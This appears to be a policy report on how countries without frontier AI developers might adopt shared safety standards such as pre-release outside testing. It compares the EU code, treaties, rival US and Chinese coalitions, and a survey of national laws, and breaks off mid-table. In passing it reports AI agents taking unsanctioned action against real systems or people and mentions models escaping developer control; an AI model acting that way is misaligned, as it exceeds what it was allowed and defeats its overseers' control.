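# How countries outside the main AI blocs would adopt shared frontier AI safety standards

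## What would be adopted, and which countries have to decide?

Frontier AI means the most capable general-purpose AI models at a given time. Companies in the United States and China build most of them, but the models and their risks reach people nearly everywhere. Since 2023, governments have responded with voluntary codes, a European law and a treaty. In September 2026, leaders from twenty countries and the European Union called for mandatory testing and common standards. Countries that build no frontier models and have not committed themselves to either the United States or China on AI have to decide how to respond to such rules. Their decisions will partly determine whether any standard becomes common in practice.

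### Frontier AI and a duty to test it

General-purpose AI (GPAI) models perform many different tasks and serve as the base for other systems. *Mapping General-Purpose AI Governance in Twenty AI Middle-Power Jurisdictions* (Schwab, Naidoo and colleagues, 2026) treats frontier AI as the subset of these models at or near the state of the art. For example, a small model that translates and drafts letters is general-purpose but not frontier AI.

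Legislators need a measurable threshold, and they usually use training compute, the number of arithmetic operations used to train a model. California's Senate Bill 53 of 2025 sets the threshold at 10^26 operations. The EU's AI Act of 2024 presumes that a model trained with more than 10^25 operations carries "systemic risk", which subjects it to stricter duties. A fixed threshold becomes outdated. The experts who chaired the drafting of the *Safety & Security Chapter* of the European Commission's Code of Practice for general-purpose AI assumed that only 5 to 15 companies would fall under the stricter duties, but warned that hundreds of models might exceed 10^25 operations within a few years.

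The argument for regulating models as well as the products that contain them is that training fixes a model's dangerous capabilities, and every system built on the model inherits them. The EU code names four risks that developers must always consider: help with chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons; large-scale cyberattacks; harmful manipulation of people; and loss of human control over the model. Some of these risks are no longer just theoretical. Schwab and colleagues report that in July 2026 the UK AI Security Institute, a public body that tests advanced models, recorded nineteen events, across ten evaluation runs, in which AI agents took unsanctioned action against real systems or people.

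In this report, a shared standard for frontier AI is a common requirement for its developers, whatever its legal form. Other definitions of "standard" vary. *The Role of AI Safety Institutes in Contributing to International Standards* (2024) gives the International Organization for Standardization (ISO) definition, "a formula that describes the best way of doing something", alongside looser ones that cover rules and norms of all kinds. A shared standard could be a duty to report serious incidents. A more demanding one would be a duty to have outsiders test a new model for dangerous capabilities before its release, which is the example used in the rest of this report.

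The EU code shows what such a duty involves. Outside evaluators need expertise in the relevant risk (biological weapons, say), skill in testing models and proper information security. The developer must give them adequate access, including, where appropriate, to the version of the model with the fewest safeguards, because a model that refuses dangerous requests may still be able to fulfil them. It must also give them computing power and enough time, which under the code means at least 20 business days for most risks. A developer may skip the outside test if the model is no riskier than one that has already passed an assessment, or if an early search found no qualified evaluator, in which case it must allow for the extra uncertainty. The developer, not the evaluator, initially judges whether the remaining risk is acceptable. Two countries could therefore both adopt "independent testing before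 release" but require different things of developers.

### Legal forms and candidates

The testing duty could be part of a technical standard, a voluntary code, a law or a treaty. Each form has at least one candidate for a shared standard, and another proposal has no legal form yet.

**The ISO/IEC standards.** ISO and the International Electrotechnical Commission (IEC) are private organisations in which national delegations vote as equals. Their joint committee on AI has published documents on terminology, the robustness of neural networks and risk management. A standard of this type could specify how to carry out a test, but nobody would have to commission one unless a legislature wrote the standard into regulation, which is how voluntary standards usually become binding. *The Role of AI Safety Institutes in Contributing to International Standards* found the process slow, with revisions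 typically every five years, and noted that most of the work up to 2024 concerned AI in general.

**The G7 Hiroshima Process.** The G7, a group of seven large advanced economies, began this process in 2023. Its *Hiroshima Process International Code of Conduct for Organizations Developing Advanced AI Systems* offers developers voluntary guidance. *Hiroshima AI Process*, by the Center for AI and Digital Policy, a research organisation, summarises the code as eleven actions. Companies can report on their practices through the OECD, an organisation of mostly rich economies, which revised the reporting format in 2026. Governments outside the G7 can take part voluntarily through the Hiroshima AI Process Friends Group. A company that endorses the code and then skips a test has broken a promise but not a law. The same is true of a developer that breaks its commitments under the Paris Call of November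 2026. According to ABC Color's *Macron reúne a gobiernos y empresas tecnológicas para impulsar la seguridad* (2026), developers undertook in the Paris Call to make it easier for qualified independent experts to evaluate their models.

**The EU's rules for general-purpose models.** These rules are law, and the European Commission's AI Office began enforcing them on 2 August 2026, according to the Commission's *Commission starts enforcing AI Act rules and new transparency requirements* (2026). The law firm Wilson Sonsini's *EU AI Act Enforcement Phase Begins* (2026) explains that the Commission can now demand access to a model, require corrective measures and impose fines of up to €15 million or 3 percent of worldwide turnover, whichever is higher. The outside test appears in the Code of Practice, which is a voluntary way to comply with the law. The Commission says most of the relevant companies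 have signed the code. A developer that doesn't sign must comply with the law in some other way.

**The Council of Europe convention on AI.** The Council of Europe is a human rights organisation separate from the EU, and its convention is open to states outside Europe. *Global AI Regulation at a Time of Transformation* (2026), by the Berlin think tank GPPi, notes that the convention binds the states that ratify it, whereas earlier international texts on AI were soft law. Its testing duty is vague, however. Article 16 of the text opened for signature (Council of Europe, 2024) obliges parties to take measures that require testing before first use "where appropriate", and it does not require the tester to be independent. The convention leaves out national defence, exempts activities that protect national security, and mostly does not cover research on systems that are not yet available for use.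 Each party may also choose whether to apply the convention's principles to private companies or to deal with them through "other appropriate measures". Norway has declared that it will apply the principles, while Ukraine has chosen other measures.

**A UN-linked institution.** Finland and Norway launched *A Call for Control of Frontier AI Models* (2026), a statement published by the President of the Republic of Finland. It asks UN member states to explore creating a body that could set standards, enable verification and convene governments when models cross certain capability thresholds. UN Secretary-General António Guterres backed the idea, as Asianet Newsable reported in *UN Chief Welcomes Call for Control of Frontier AI Models by Finland* (2026). The statement is not binding and specifies no thresholds, as the Hindustan Times noted in *World leaders call for global oversight of frontier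 AI models* (2026).

No single shared standard for frontier AI is in force. The EU has a binding rule, but only for models on its own market. The Hiroshima code has wider support but no legal force. The convention would bind states across several continents. Wahl's *Anniversary of CoE's AI Convention* notes that it needs five ratifications to take effect, three of them from Council of Europe members. In October 2026 the Dutch government's treaty database listed 21 signatories and one ratification, the EU's (*Council of Europe Framework Convention on Artificial Intelligence*).

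### Three senses of adoption

A country can adopt a standard by joining, by enacting or by following, and these come apart more easily than one might expect.

A country joins an international regime by signing up to it as a state. Signing a treaty expresses support, but only ratification makes the state a full party. Portfolio's *Aláírni könnyű, betartani már nehezebb* (2026), a Hungarian analysis whose title means roughly "easy to sign, harder to keep", adds that even before ratifying, signatories must refrain from acts that would defeat the treaty's purpose. It describes the convention's present state as "expressive hard law", the lawyer Mujib Jimoh's phrase for a text that has the form of binding law but for now works mainly as a signal. Uruguay signed in September 2025 and has not ratified, so it has joined only as a signatory.

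Enacting a standard means writing the duty into domestic law. The leaders of Kenya, Singapore and South Africa endorsed the Finnish-Norwegian call, which includes a demand for mandatory testing, in September 2026. Less than two months earlier, Schwab and colleagues had finished checking the laws and guidance of twenty jurisdictions, including those three, and found that none of those outside the EU imposed a binding evaluation duty on model developers. The three leaders endorsed a statement rather than joining a regime, since no regime exists yet. Even if one did and Kenya joined it, a developer selling in Nairobi would have no new obligation under Kenyan law until parliament or a regulator acted.

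A legislature may also copy the testing duty from the EU code without its government signing anything. Nigeria is on neither the October list of convention signatories nor the original list of leaders behind the call, but Schwab and colleagues count its draft laws, along with Kenya's, among the most demanding in their sample for companies that provide AI. Many such drafts never become law.

A country can follow a standard without its government doing anything. Suppose an American company has outsiders test a model to satisfy the EU, then sells the same model in Paraguay. Paraguayans would be using a tested model even though their government has neither joined nor enacted anything. But Paraguay has no say in what the evaluators look for and no right to see the results, and it cannot object if the company later offers a different version outside Europe. How often companies apply EU safeguards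 abroad is disputed.

Formal adoption also does not guarantee practical adoption. A state could ratify a treaty and pass a testing law, and its citizens could still download an untested model from a developer the law cannot reach. Discussion tends to focus on lists of signatories because they are easy to compile, but they record only which states have joined. Protection from a dangerous model depends much more on which rules its developer follows.

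### The countries in question

A country without a frontier developer has no company that trains frontier models, so it cannot regulate them where they are made. Schwab and colleagues classify countries by where developers are headquartered and by California's threshold of 10^26 training operations, as of July 2026. France and Canada are the borderline cases because Mistral AI and Cohere train general-purpose models there, though outside estimates put those models below the threshold. The United Kingdom also counts as a country without a frontier developer because Google DeepMind's parent company is American, but this is debatable because DeepMind does much of its work in London.

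That definition covers almost every state in the world. A non-aligned country is one that meets it and has not committed its AI policy to the United States or China. The name recalls the Non-Aligned Movement of the Cold War, but membership of that movement does not determine whether a country counts. Commitment is a matter of degree, so classifying some governments will be a judgement call.

Two more familiar terms, "middle power" and "Global South", describe different groups of countries. A middle power is a state below the superpowers with enough market, diplomatic or regulatory influence to affect others. Scholars disagree about the threshold. The analyst Anton Leicht uses the term for the most advanced economies outside the United States and China, while Schwab and colleagues also include Kenya and Nigeria. Both uses include close American allies and exclude small states such as Paraguay.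 "Global South" refers to countries grouped by development and history. Adan, in *The Case for Including the Global South in AI Governance Discussions*, counts China as part of it, along with OECD members such as Mexico and Costa Rica, so this usage includes one of the two powers whose influence is at issue. Singapore is too rich for most lists of the Global South, but its wealth doesn't stop it from being non-aligned.

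Like Kenya, Canada and South Korea face the practical difficulty that frontier developers are based elsewhere. They are military allies of the United States, so their choices are not evidence of what an uncommitted government would do, but they are useful for comparison. If Canada and Kenya both stop at voluntary guidance, the reason is probably not non-alignment, but it might be the lack of a domestic developer. EU members are a separate case because the EU has already legislated for them.

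Adan, writing before the first international AI safety summit in 2023, argued that a regime that starts with a few countries will probably fail unless others join, because AI capabilities spread as development gets cheaper. She accepted that few states host the developers, and that agreement among those states may be enough to reduce most of the risk for the time being.

### The two-bloc picture

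Adan also worried about rival coalitions. She argued that if Western governments kept the Global South out of their discussions, China could step in, and she pointed to its Belt and Road investments and to an AI study group within BRICS, the club of large emerging economies. Events since then have made this worry more plausible. The United States launched Pax Silica, a coalition on supply chains for AI, chips and minerals, in December 2025. The World Artificial Intelligence Cooperation Organization (WAICO), which China initiated, was established in Shanghai in July 2026.

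There is a reasonable case that the world is splitting into two AI blocs. A handful of suppliers in the United States and China provide advanced chips, cloud services and the best models. A government that runs its hospitals and ministries on one side's technology will find it expensive to switch, and the supplier's government can attach political conditions. On this view, countries would adopt safety standards along with the technology. A non-aligned country would end up with the rules of whichever power supplies it, or would avoid both sets for fear of offending either power, and a global standard would first require an agreement between the United States and China.

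If this hypothesis is right, few states should belong to the organisations of both powers, a country's AI law should resemble that of its main supplier, and few of one power's partners should adopt a standard sponsored by the other. The main alternative is multi-alignment, in which governments work with rival powers at the same time on different matters. If that is the norm, memberships will overlap and governments will borrow rules from several places. The signatories of the Finnish-Norwegian call include the leaders of Germany, Kazakhstan and South Africa but of neither superpower, which fits multi-alignment better. This is a weak test, because signing required very little of them.

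## Does the world divide into two AI blocs?

A stronger test is to compare the signatories of the Finnish-Norwegian call with the members of the organisations that the United States and China have each built. The comparison partly supports the two-bloc picture, because none of the countries publicly named as founders of China's organisation is a known member of the American one. The picture is less useful for predicting who will support safety standards, because several American partners and at least one Chinese partner backed the call for mandatory testing, which the United States opposes.

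### Pax Silica and WAICO

Pax Silica covers energy, manufacturing and AI infrastructure as well as chips and minerals, according to *Tracking Pax Silica’s Evolution* (2026), a timeline by ITIF, a technology think tank in Washington. Jewish Insider's *State Department champions economic initiative uniting allies toward AI, tech collaboration* (2026) describes the initiative's aim as reducing global dependence on China. The National's *At the US Institute of Peace, the US announced new initiatives* (2026) reported that Pax Pass, a project announced in June 2026, is for partners that ship AI goods through Panama.

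Seven countries signed the founding Pax Silica declaration in December 2025: the United States, the United Kingdom, Japan, South Korea, Singapore, Australia and Israel. Digital Policy Alert, a database of government measures, also lists the Netherlands and the United Arab Emirates among the countries that announced it. India joined later. The largest expansion was at a second summit in Washington on 25 June 2026, when nine or ten new parties signed (counts differ). The European Commission signed for the whole EU the same day, according to its *Commission signs Pax Silica declaration* (2026). By August, ITIF counted 25 signatories.

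China's organisation took longer to form. Premier Li Qiang proposed it at an AI conference in Shanghai in July 2025, according to the Shanghai Municipal Government's *China proposes global cooperation body on AI* (2025). On 16 July 2026, governments signed the agreement that established WAICO as an intergovernmental organisation with its headquarters in Shanghai. *29 countries sign agreement on establishing World AI Cooperation Organization* (2026), from the Chinese state news agency Xinhua, summarises its aims as international cooperation and global governance that make AI "beneficial, safe and fair". Before the signing, the Chinese state broadcaster CGTN (2026) had put more emphasis on development, saying the organisation would answer the Global South's call to bridge the digital divide and help countries cooperate on innovation.

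The identities of the 29 founders are less clear than their number. The Mexican newspaper El Financiero noted that China's foreign ministry named only a few of them. Xinhua lists Kazakhstan, Laos, Pakistan, Russia and Indonesia. TNW's *29 countries sign a treaty to establish the World AI Cooperation Organization* (2026) and the Brazilian business magazine Exame's *O que é a WAICO, a nova organização mundial de inteligência artificial* (2026) both list Russia, Belarus, Serbia, Cuba, Brazil and Venezuela, plus ten African and twelve Asian countries, for a total of 28. The missing founder is probably China, whose foreign minister, Wang Yi, signed the agreement, but the published counts do not confirm this.

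### Who has joined what

The Call for Control and the Paris Call belong to neither superpower. The President of Finland published the Call for Control's first list of twenty countries on 21 September 2026, and nine more soon joined, according to The Independent Singapore's *Singapore Prime Minister Lawrence Wong*. By 28 October the total had passed thirty, according to the Moldovan outlet Deschide.md's *Maia Sandu convoacă Consiliul Național de Securitate, în urma atacului cibernetic*. The countries that had not joined in the first days included the two superpowers, the United Kingdom, France, Japan and India, according to Stanciuc (2026), in *Dutch government publishes frontier AI control call*.

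France launched its own text, the Paris Call, seven weeks later. Six governments signed it on 9 November: Bahrain, Canada, Finland, France, Norway and the Netherlands, according to the Prime Minister of Canada's *Joint declaration on Paris call for AI safety and security* (2026). Japan, the United Kingdom and Sierra Leone took part in the meeting, ABC Color reported, but are not among that day's signatories. The text is still open to others.

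The table shows where fifteen countries stand on these four lists. In the columns for Pax Silica and WAICO, a dash means only that the sources named above do not show the country as a member, not that it stayed out. The last two columns show each country's status on the date given, and some countries marked "No" may have signed since.

| Country | Pax Silica | WAICO | Call for Control (21 September 2026) | Paris Call (9 November 2026) |
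|---|---|---|---|---|
| Singapore | Yes | – | Yes | No |
| United Arab Emirates | Yes | – | Yes | No |
| Australia | Yes | – | Yes | No |
| India | Yes | – | No | No |
| Japan | Yes | – | No | No (attended) |
| United Kingdom | Yes | – | No | No (attended) |
| France | Through the EU | – | No | Yes |
| Kazakhstan | – | Yes | Yes | No |
| Brazil | – | Yes | No | No |
| Indonesia | – | Yes | No | No |
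| Pakistan | – | Yes | No | No |
| Serbia | – | Yes | No | No |
| Kenya | – | – | Yes | No |
| South Africa | – | – | Yes | No |
| Bahrain | – | – | Yes | Yes |

No country in the table has a "Yes" for both Pax Silica and WAICO. An overlap is still possible, because the ministry and press counts don't name WAICO's ten African founders or eight of its twelve Asian ones. If there is none, the two-bloc picture is partly right, in that countries seem to join only one of the organisations that powers have built around their own industries.

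That may have more to do with the subject matter than with loyalty. Pax Silica exists largely to reduce reliance on China, so a WAICO founder that joined it would be helping to build supply chains that bypass its own partner. Testing whether a model can help make a biological weapon involves no such conflict.

### Can a country belong to only one bloc?

Kazakhstan is the clearest case against dividing the world into two AI blocs. Its president, Kassym-Jomart Tokayev, was in Shanghai to meet Xi Jinping when Kazakhstan became a founder of WAICO. Two months later, Tokayev signed the Call for Control.

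More countries crossed bloc lines from the American side. Of the twenty countries on the Call's first list, Australia, Singapore and the United Arab Emirates are members of Pax Silica, and another eight belong to the EU, for which the Commission had signed Pax Silica in June. The Commission's president, Ursula von der Leyen, also signed the Call. So at least eleven of the twenty had a tie to the American coalition and signed against its leader's known wishes. The Jakarta Post reported that President Donald Trump had vowed, two days before the Call appeared, not to allow the "destruction" of the AI industry. The day after it appeared, Trump told the UN that the United States would reject any globalist plan to control AI, according to Reporter.gr's *Το «Group Chat» των ισχυρών του κόσμου*, a Greek report that draws on the Wall Street Journal. Signing required little of these countries, but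 it carried some political risk.

The same count also gives some support to the two-bloc picture. Eleven countries with ties to Pax Silica signed on the first day, compared with one named founder of WAICO. Brazil, Indonesia, Pakistan, Serbia and five others did not. If nearly all the support for a safety standard comes from one side's partners, the standard could come to be seen as belonging to that side, and governments close to China might avoid it for that reason.

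A more mundane explanation is how the organisers recruited. The Norwegian prime minister, Jonas Gahr Støre, told the Wall Street Journal that Canada's Mark Carney had replied to the idea by text message within ten minutes. A list that leaders assemble in a few days from their phone contacts will lean towards their friends. The later signatories should make it clearer which explanation is right. If the countries that joined after September include several WAICO founders, the lean was mostly due to whom the organisers happened to know. Kenya and South Africa could also be among the unnamed African founders. If one of them is, the overlap would double, and if both are, it would treble.

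Countries from both blocs have signed the same text when its commitments were weak. In February 2025, after the AI summit in Paris, dozens of countries signed a statement on inclusive and sustainable AI. The list published by the Prime Minister of Canada (2025) includes China, Brazil, Indonesia, Kazakhstan and Serbia, which all later joined WAICO, as well as Japan, Australia, India and Singapore, which all later joined Pax Silica. The United States and the United Kingdom declined to sign. The statement committed governments to very little, which is probably why so many signed it. A binding duty to test would be much harder to agree on, but not because countries generally refuse to sign the same document as the other bloc.

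The Council of Europe convention also fits poorly with a division into two blocs. The United States signed it in September 2024, under President Joe Biden, but has since turned against international rules of this kind. Its partners can therefore infer little from its signature about what they would now have to do to stay on good terms with it. A bloc's position can change with an election in the leading country, which gives a cautious partner some reason not to copy it too closely.

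A country can join one AI organisation and later adopt AI rules made elsewhere, as Serbia may do. It founded the Shanghai-based WAICO with China and is also a candidate for EU membership. Candidates have to adopt EU law before they join, so joining would require Serbia to adopt the AI Act, whatever WAICO decides.

### Does either bloc have a standard to hand on?

Countries can adopt safety rules along with their supplier's technology only if the supplier has rules to pass on. The stated aims of Pax Silica and WAICO don't require developers to test frontier models or to let outsiders test them.

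The closest thing the American coalition has to a shared AI standard is a commitment to regulate lightly. By August 2026, 35 countries had signed what ITIF calls the AI Opportunity Statement, ten more than had signed the supply-chain declaration. The statement covers access to AI, its development and deployment, and digital infrastructure. MLex's *US publishes list of nations signing Pax Silica AI declaration* (2026), which appears to describe the same document, summarises it as a commitment to pro-growth policies over strict regulation.

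People could disagree about how far that promise would stop a government from requiring testing. A requirement that applied only to a few foreign developers, and not to local companies, could pass as pro-growth, and what counts as "strict" is a matter of opinion. But companies that opposed such a law would certainly cite the statement, and American trade negotiators might too. The overlap between this statement and the Call for Control would matter most, because a government on both lists has endorsed mandatory testing and light regulation within three months, and will at some point have to decide how to interpret the two commitments together.

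The American position at the UN is consistent with the statement. At a UN dialogue on AI in July 2026, the United States argued that heavy regulation would stifle breakthroughs, according to TNW. In September the White House science adviser, Michael Kratsios, said the speed of progress was no reason to constrain AI with new global governance structures.

China talks about safety more readily, but WAICO has not turned that talk into requirements. El Financiero observed in July that few details had emerged in the year since Li's proposal. At the UN dialogue, Beijing offered its low-cost open-source models, which it presented as a public good that could narrow inequality between countries. An Asian diplomat quoted by TNW pointed to China's progress in helping South-East Asian countries build AI capacity. Many governments want these models and this help, but neither is a safety standard.

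Not every founder joined in the hope of getting one, either. Kazakhstan's minister for AI, Zhaslan Madiyev, said after the ceremony that the organisation would let countries help guide global governance while making sure that regulation did not hold back innovation, a view similar to Washington's.

WAICO is less than five months old and might still write a standard. Exame argues that its decisions will carry diplomatic weight and could influence national policy because its members are governments. The magazine expects fragmentation, with companies facing different requirements depending on which geopolitical bloc is closest to their market. That may prove right for data or procurement rules. But the candidate frontier safety standards that a country could adopt in December 2026 all come from outside both powers' organisations.

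### Do the suppliers set the rules?

The two-bloc picture is strongest in computing power, because so few countries have enough to train frontier models. Even the United Kingdom cannot compete with the United States or China in computing power or number of developers, according to The National's *King Charles leads push against 'misuse' of AI technology* (2026). The gap is far wider for Kenya or Kazakhstan.

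This kind of dependence has already changed how governments behave. At the G7 summit in Évian in June 2026, European leaders called on the United States to share access to its latest models, amid concern about new American export controls. The National's *G7 pitches trusted partnership to AI chiefs* (2026) quotes von der Leyen telling leaders and technology executives that it was in both sides' "mutual interest" for Europeans to use the best models safely. If the EU has to ask, despite its large market and its own AI law, a smaller state can hardly assume that its access will continue, and so has reason to avoid annoying its supplier.

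But export controls determine who may have a model, not what safety tests its developer must run before anyone has it. A supplier's government can still use export controls to pressure other countries over their safety rules, for instance by threatening to withhold models from countries that regulate them. The important question is whether this pressure works.

The EU is the best case to examine because it had the most to lose. On 17 June its leaders asked for access, and on 25 June the Commission signed Pax Silica. On 2 August the Commission began to enforce its rules for general-purpose models, which apply to the same American developers. The first two events may have been connected, in which case Europe's dependence pushed it into an American coalition on supply chains but did not stop it from regulating American models. This may not generalise, because the EU had passed its law two years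 earlier and its market is too valuable for most developers to abandon. A country that starts from nothing in 2027 will have less to bargain with.

"The supplier" is also more than one actor. While Trump was rejecting global controls at the UN, OpenAI's Sam Altman told the same gathering that laboratories in San Francisco should not make the most important decisions alone. Anthropic's Dario Amodei offered the Security Council proposals that included an international ban on using AI to develop biological weapons. OpenAI, Anthropic and Microsoft then signed the Paris Call, accepting in principle that they should comply with safety standards that national authorities set or recognise. The text does not specify which nation's authorities, so an American company could recognise only American ones. The ten companies that signed on the day did not include Google, Meta, xAI or any Chinese developer.

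The main AI powers also depend on other countries. The Dutch company ASML makes machines that manufacturers need to produce the most advanced chips. The National reported in December that Amodei's push for a further measure to limit China's access to chips met opposition in the Netherlands. The Dutch government has signed both the Call and the Paris Call, and the EU's signature ties the Netherlands to Pax Silica. The Netherlands is a partner of the United States, but it has its own interests and leverage on chip exports.

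Chinese supply works differently because so much of it consists of open models. Once a ministry in Jakarta has downloaded such a model, the developer cannot switch it off, so Beijing has less influence over the ministry. But nobody can recall the copy if a later test finds something dangerous, and the supplier also has one less way to extend its safeguards to countries that rely on these models.

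### Are Europe and the other rule-makers followers?

European countries, Canada, Australia and Japan, which a two-bloc map would show as followers of the United States, lead it in writing proposals. The Call and the Paris Call both began in Europe. Carney has suggested a global body for "technological stability", analogous to the institutions that oversee finance. The United States sent its Treasury secretary to the Paris meeting but signed nothing.

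Governments outside Europe have also contributed. Leaders from 31 countries met online on 28 October to discuss what should follow the Call (the figure is from *Ministrul Dan Neculăescu* in the Romanian newspaper Cotidianul). At the meeting, Singapore's prime minister, Lawrence Wong, proposed that interested countries pilot a scheme for reporting AI incidents. The model was aviation, where investigators study near misses as well as crashes. The wider group discussed a framework of principles that every state could accept and developers could apply, and experts from the interested states are to work on the possible mechanisms. Singapore belongs to Pax Silica, but its proposal did not come from either power.

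The United Kingdom is harder to place. It helped found Pax Silica, did not sign the Call in September, and attended the Paris meeting without signing there. It nevertheless wants to lead. The UK government's *PM call with President Macron of France* (2026) sets out a plan to advance international AI standards when Britain holds the presidency of the G20 group of major economies in 2027. The prime minister, Andy Burnham, has spoken of a regulatory "coalition of the willing" and promised to outline it at the G20 meeting in Florida in December 2026. On 4 December, at Buckingham Palace, King Charles III launched a set of principles under which developers and deployers would share responsibility for foreseeable harms. Executives from OpenAI, Anthropic, Google DeepMind, Nvidia, Microsoft and Amazon attended the launch, but The National noted that the principles are not meant to shape future regulation.

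The G20's advantage over the other venues is that the United States, China, India, Brazil and Indonesia all belong to it. But it works by consensus, and a text that all of them accept may look more like the February 2025 statement than the EU's code.

Countries outside the two blocs are active on AI safety, but their efforts are poorly coordinated. Five of the six governments that signed the Paris Call had already signed Finland and Norway's call, so the second text added only France. The published versions of the Paris Call also differ slightly. The one on the Canadian prime minister's site calls for urgent results in transparency, incident reporting and risk management, while the Élysée's *Paris Call for AI safety and security* (2026) adds verification. That may just be a late edit. But verification, meaning a way to check that developers and states do what they have promised, is the part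 of any regime that the two powers would find hardest to accept.

Many analysts told the Wall Street Journal that a global standards body would have little effect unless the American and Chinese governments supported it, and the countries pushing hardest for safeguards are mostly consumers of AI. This objection is serious, but it differs from the claim that these countries are followers. Countries that make their own rules can still fail because nobody powerful listens to them. A country deciding whether to join would want to know if that is likely, and it could not learn this from a list of which countries support which power.

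### Talks between Washington and Beijing

The United States and China have begun to talk about AI. In July 2026, TNW reported that they were preparing their first official AI talks under Trump. On 20 September, the day before Finland and Norway published the Call, American and Chinese economic officials discussed creating a channel to communicate about AI concerns, according to The Jakarta Post. The Straits Times' *Singapore joins EU and other nations in call for control* adds that the two sides pledged further talks on AI safety, and that AI was expected to be on the agenda when Trump and Xi met four days later.

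These steps are modest. A channel lets one government warn or question another, for example after an AI agent breaks into a foreign network. It does not require any developer to run a test, and a pledge of further talks requires even less. Washington was also expanding a coalition against dependence on China during the same months, so the talks do not mean that the rivalry is fading.

They do point to an outcome that the two-bloc picture leaves out. The United States and China might settle some safety questions between themselves, because each is exposed to accidents at the other's companies and they can act without anyone else's permission. Non-aligned countries would then face one set of rules instead of two, but would have had no part in writing it. Warnings shared through a bilateral channel would also reach only the two governments. If an American or Chinese company's model caused a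 serious incident in Nairobi, the arrangement would give the Kenyan government no right to learn what the developer knew. Countries in Kenya's position would therefore have reason to want a wider scheme, such as the one Wong proposed, even if the two powers got on well.

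## What rules for frontier AI have these countries made themselves?

Passing a domestic law shows more commitment than signing an international agreement, because a legislature has to decide who must comply and what happens if they don't. Countries without a frontier developer have written a great deal about advanced AI, but very little of it is binding, and the binding rules rarely apply to the companies that train models. South Korea is the main exception outside the EU. Of the nine non-aligned countries that researchers have examined closely, none had a law in force at the end of July 2026 that required developers to assess or test their models.

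### How researchers surveyed twenty jurisdictions

Most of the evidence comes from Schwab and colleagues, who studied the EU and nineteen national jurisdictions. Nine of the nineteen are more or less non-aligned: Brazil, Chile, India, Kenya, Nigeria, Peru, Singapore, South Africa and the United Arab Emirates. Counting India, Singapore and the Emirates as non-aligned is a judgement call, since all three belong to Pax Silica. The other ten are Australia, Canada, France, Germany, Israel, Japan, South Korea, Switzerland, Taiwan and the United Kingdom.

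The researchers chose the sample for regional spread and for the languages they could read. They then scored each country on six measures, including economic weight and participation in AI diplomacy, to check that the sample covered a wide range. The scores ran from 3.42 out of ten for Kenya to 8.15 for France. The sample is varied but not representative, and it includes no small, poor states.

In each jurisdiction the team looked for provisions in four areas, which roughly follow a model from development to accident:

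- **Systemic risk assessment:** a duty to assess dangers that could cause a serious incident or disrupt a whole sector.
- **Evaluation and verification:** a duty on a named party to measure what a model does, or to check claims about it.
- **Prohibitions:** bans on particular uses, capabilities or outcomes, together with any arrangements for detecting breaches.
- **Serious incident reporting:** a duty to notify someone after grave harm has occurred.

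A document counted only if it defined general-purpose AI or a type of it, such as generative AI, or responded to risks specific to such models, so an ordinary AI ethics policy would not qualify.

Schwab and colleagues recorded a "confirmed absence" of a rule only after a researcher had searched every type of official source and an outside expert had reviewed the country's results without pointing to anything else. This is the most useful part of their method, because most trackers of AI law list only the rules that exist, so a country with no rule looks the same as a country that nobody checked. They recorded 382 provisions from 101 documents, and 205 confirmed absences. They stopped on 30 July 2026, so anything that a parliament passed in the autumn is missing.

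AI models helped extract 471 of these 587 records, 98 of them from translated text. A researcher checked every field against the original document, but nobody on the team read Korean, Arabic, Hebrew or German well, so the Korean entries, for example, are more likely to contain errors than the Indian ones.

Two other limits matter more. The study excludes defence and national security, where governments may keep their most serious rules on frontier models, often unpublished. It also takes its categories from EU, OECD and G7 documents, so the EU scores well partly because its own documents helped define them, and a country with a different approach could appear to have fewer rules than it does. For example, the study would not count a duty to report near misses, because it counts only duties that apply once harm has occurred.

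### Agreement on form, difference in force

Sixteen of the twenty jurisdictions have provisions in at least three of the four areas, and eleven have provisions in all four. (The paper's conclusion gives fifteen for the first figure, but its country-by-country results support sixteen if Chile's unpassed bill counts.) Only 22 percent of the provisions are in binding law, though, and the EU and Brazil account for more than half of those. Only the EU, the United Kingdom, Australia, Japan and Brazil have more than one provision in every area.

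Schwab and colleagues summarise this as agreement on form and difference in force. Governments' documents cover similar topics, often in similar words, but differ in whether anyone has to obey them. Japan and Kenya would match the EU on a checklist of topics, since both cover all four areas with documents that apply across the economy, but neither has a binding law on general-purpose AI.

The gap is widest in evaluation, which includes the duty to test before release. The researchers found 136 provisions on evaluation, six of them in binding law. Four of the six require someone to carry out a test or check, but only two of those apply to the company that built the model, one in the EU's AI Act and the other in Article 30 of South Korea's AI Basic Act. This count contradicts the paper's abstract, which states that no jurisdiction outside the EU imposes such a duty on developers. The discrepancy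 may be due to different readings of Article 30, since the Korean safety measures for the most powerful systems are in Article 32, according to the Stimson Center's *South Korea's AI Basic Act*. On either reading, no non-aligned country imposes such a duty.

The testing provisions are also weak. Ninety of the 136 let the party being evaluated run the evaluation itself, and thirty allow an independent outsider to run it, with some allowing either. Most name a type of test but don't define what counts as failing it. Only two, one in the EU code and one in a British document, mention testing how much a model adds to what a user could already do, which is the most important question for biological weapons.

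About half of the bans on particular uses are binding, but governments have mostly banned things that were already close to illegal, such as AI-generated sexual images of children. Of 127 prohibitions, 90 concern a use and 24 a capability. Only one concerns chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons, and none concerns offensive cyber capabilities. More than half of the prohibitions give no indication of who would notice a breach.

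These countries have made the fewest rules on incident reporting. Ten of the twenty jurisdictions have no reporting duty of their own, and outside the EU no model provider has a binding duty to report a serious incident. Singapore's prime minister proposed an international reporting pilot in October 2026, but Singapore's framework for generative AI only recommends reporting incidents above a threshold it doesn't specify.

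Outside the EU and South Korea, binding duties mostly fall on organisations that some authority already supervised for other reasons, such as courts and online platforms. Anton Leicht argues that countries without frontier developers achieve more by governing how people use AI than by trying to constrain those who build it, and Schwab and colleagues observe that most of these countries already govern use. That may well be enough for a biased hiring tool or a faulty diagnosis, but the case for it is much weaker for the risks that motivate frontier standards. A rule for courts or online platforms does little to stop somebody from using a model to plan an attack, and it does nothing about a model that escapes its developer's control.

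Guidance can put pressure on companies even when it isn't legally binding. A Japanese expert told the researchers that companies understand guidance from a ministry to mean "obey". The central bank of the United Arab Emirates issued its AI guidance as soft law, but a bank that ignored it would risk its licence. So some of the other 78 percent does influence what companies do. This informal pressure depends on an existing relationship with the regulator, however, and a developer in California doesn't need a licence from the Emirati central bank.

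### The nine non-aligned countries

The results look weaker for the non-aligned countries taken alone. The table shows their position on 30 July 2026, as Schwab and colleagues coded it.

| Country | Areas covered, of four | Binding law in force | Other material |
|---|---|---|---|
| Brazil | 4 | 18 provisions, on courts, elections and crime | AI bill |
| India | 4 | 1 provision, on online intermediaries | Guidelines and committee proposals |
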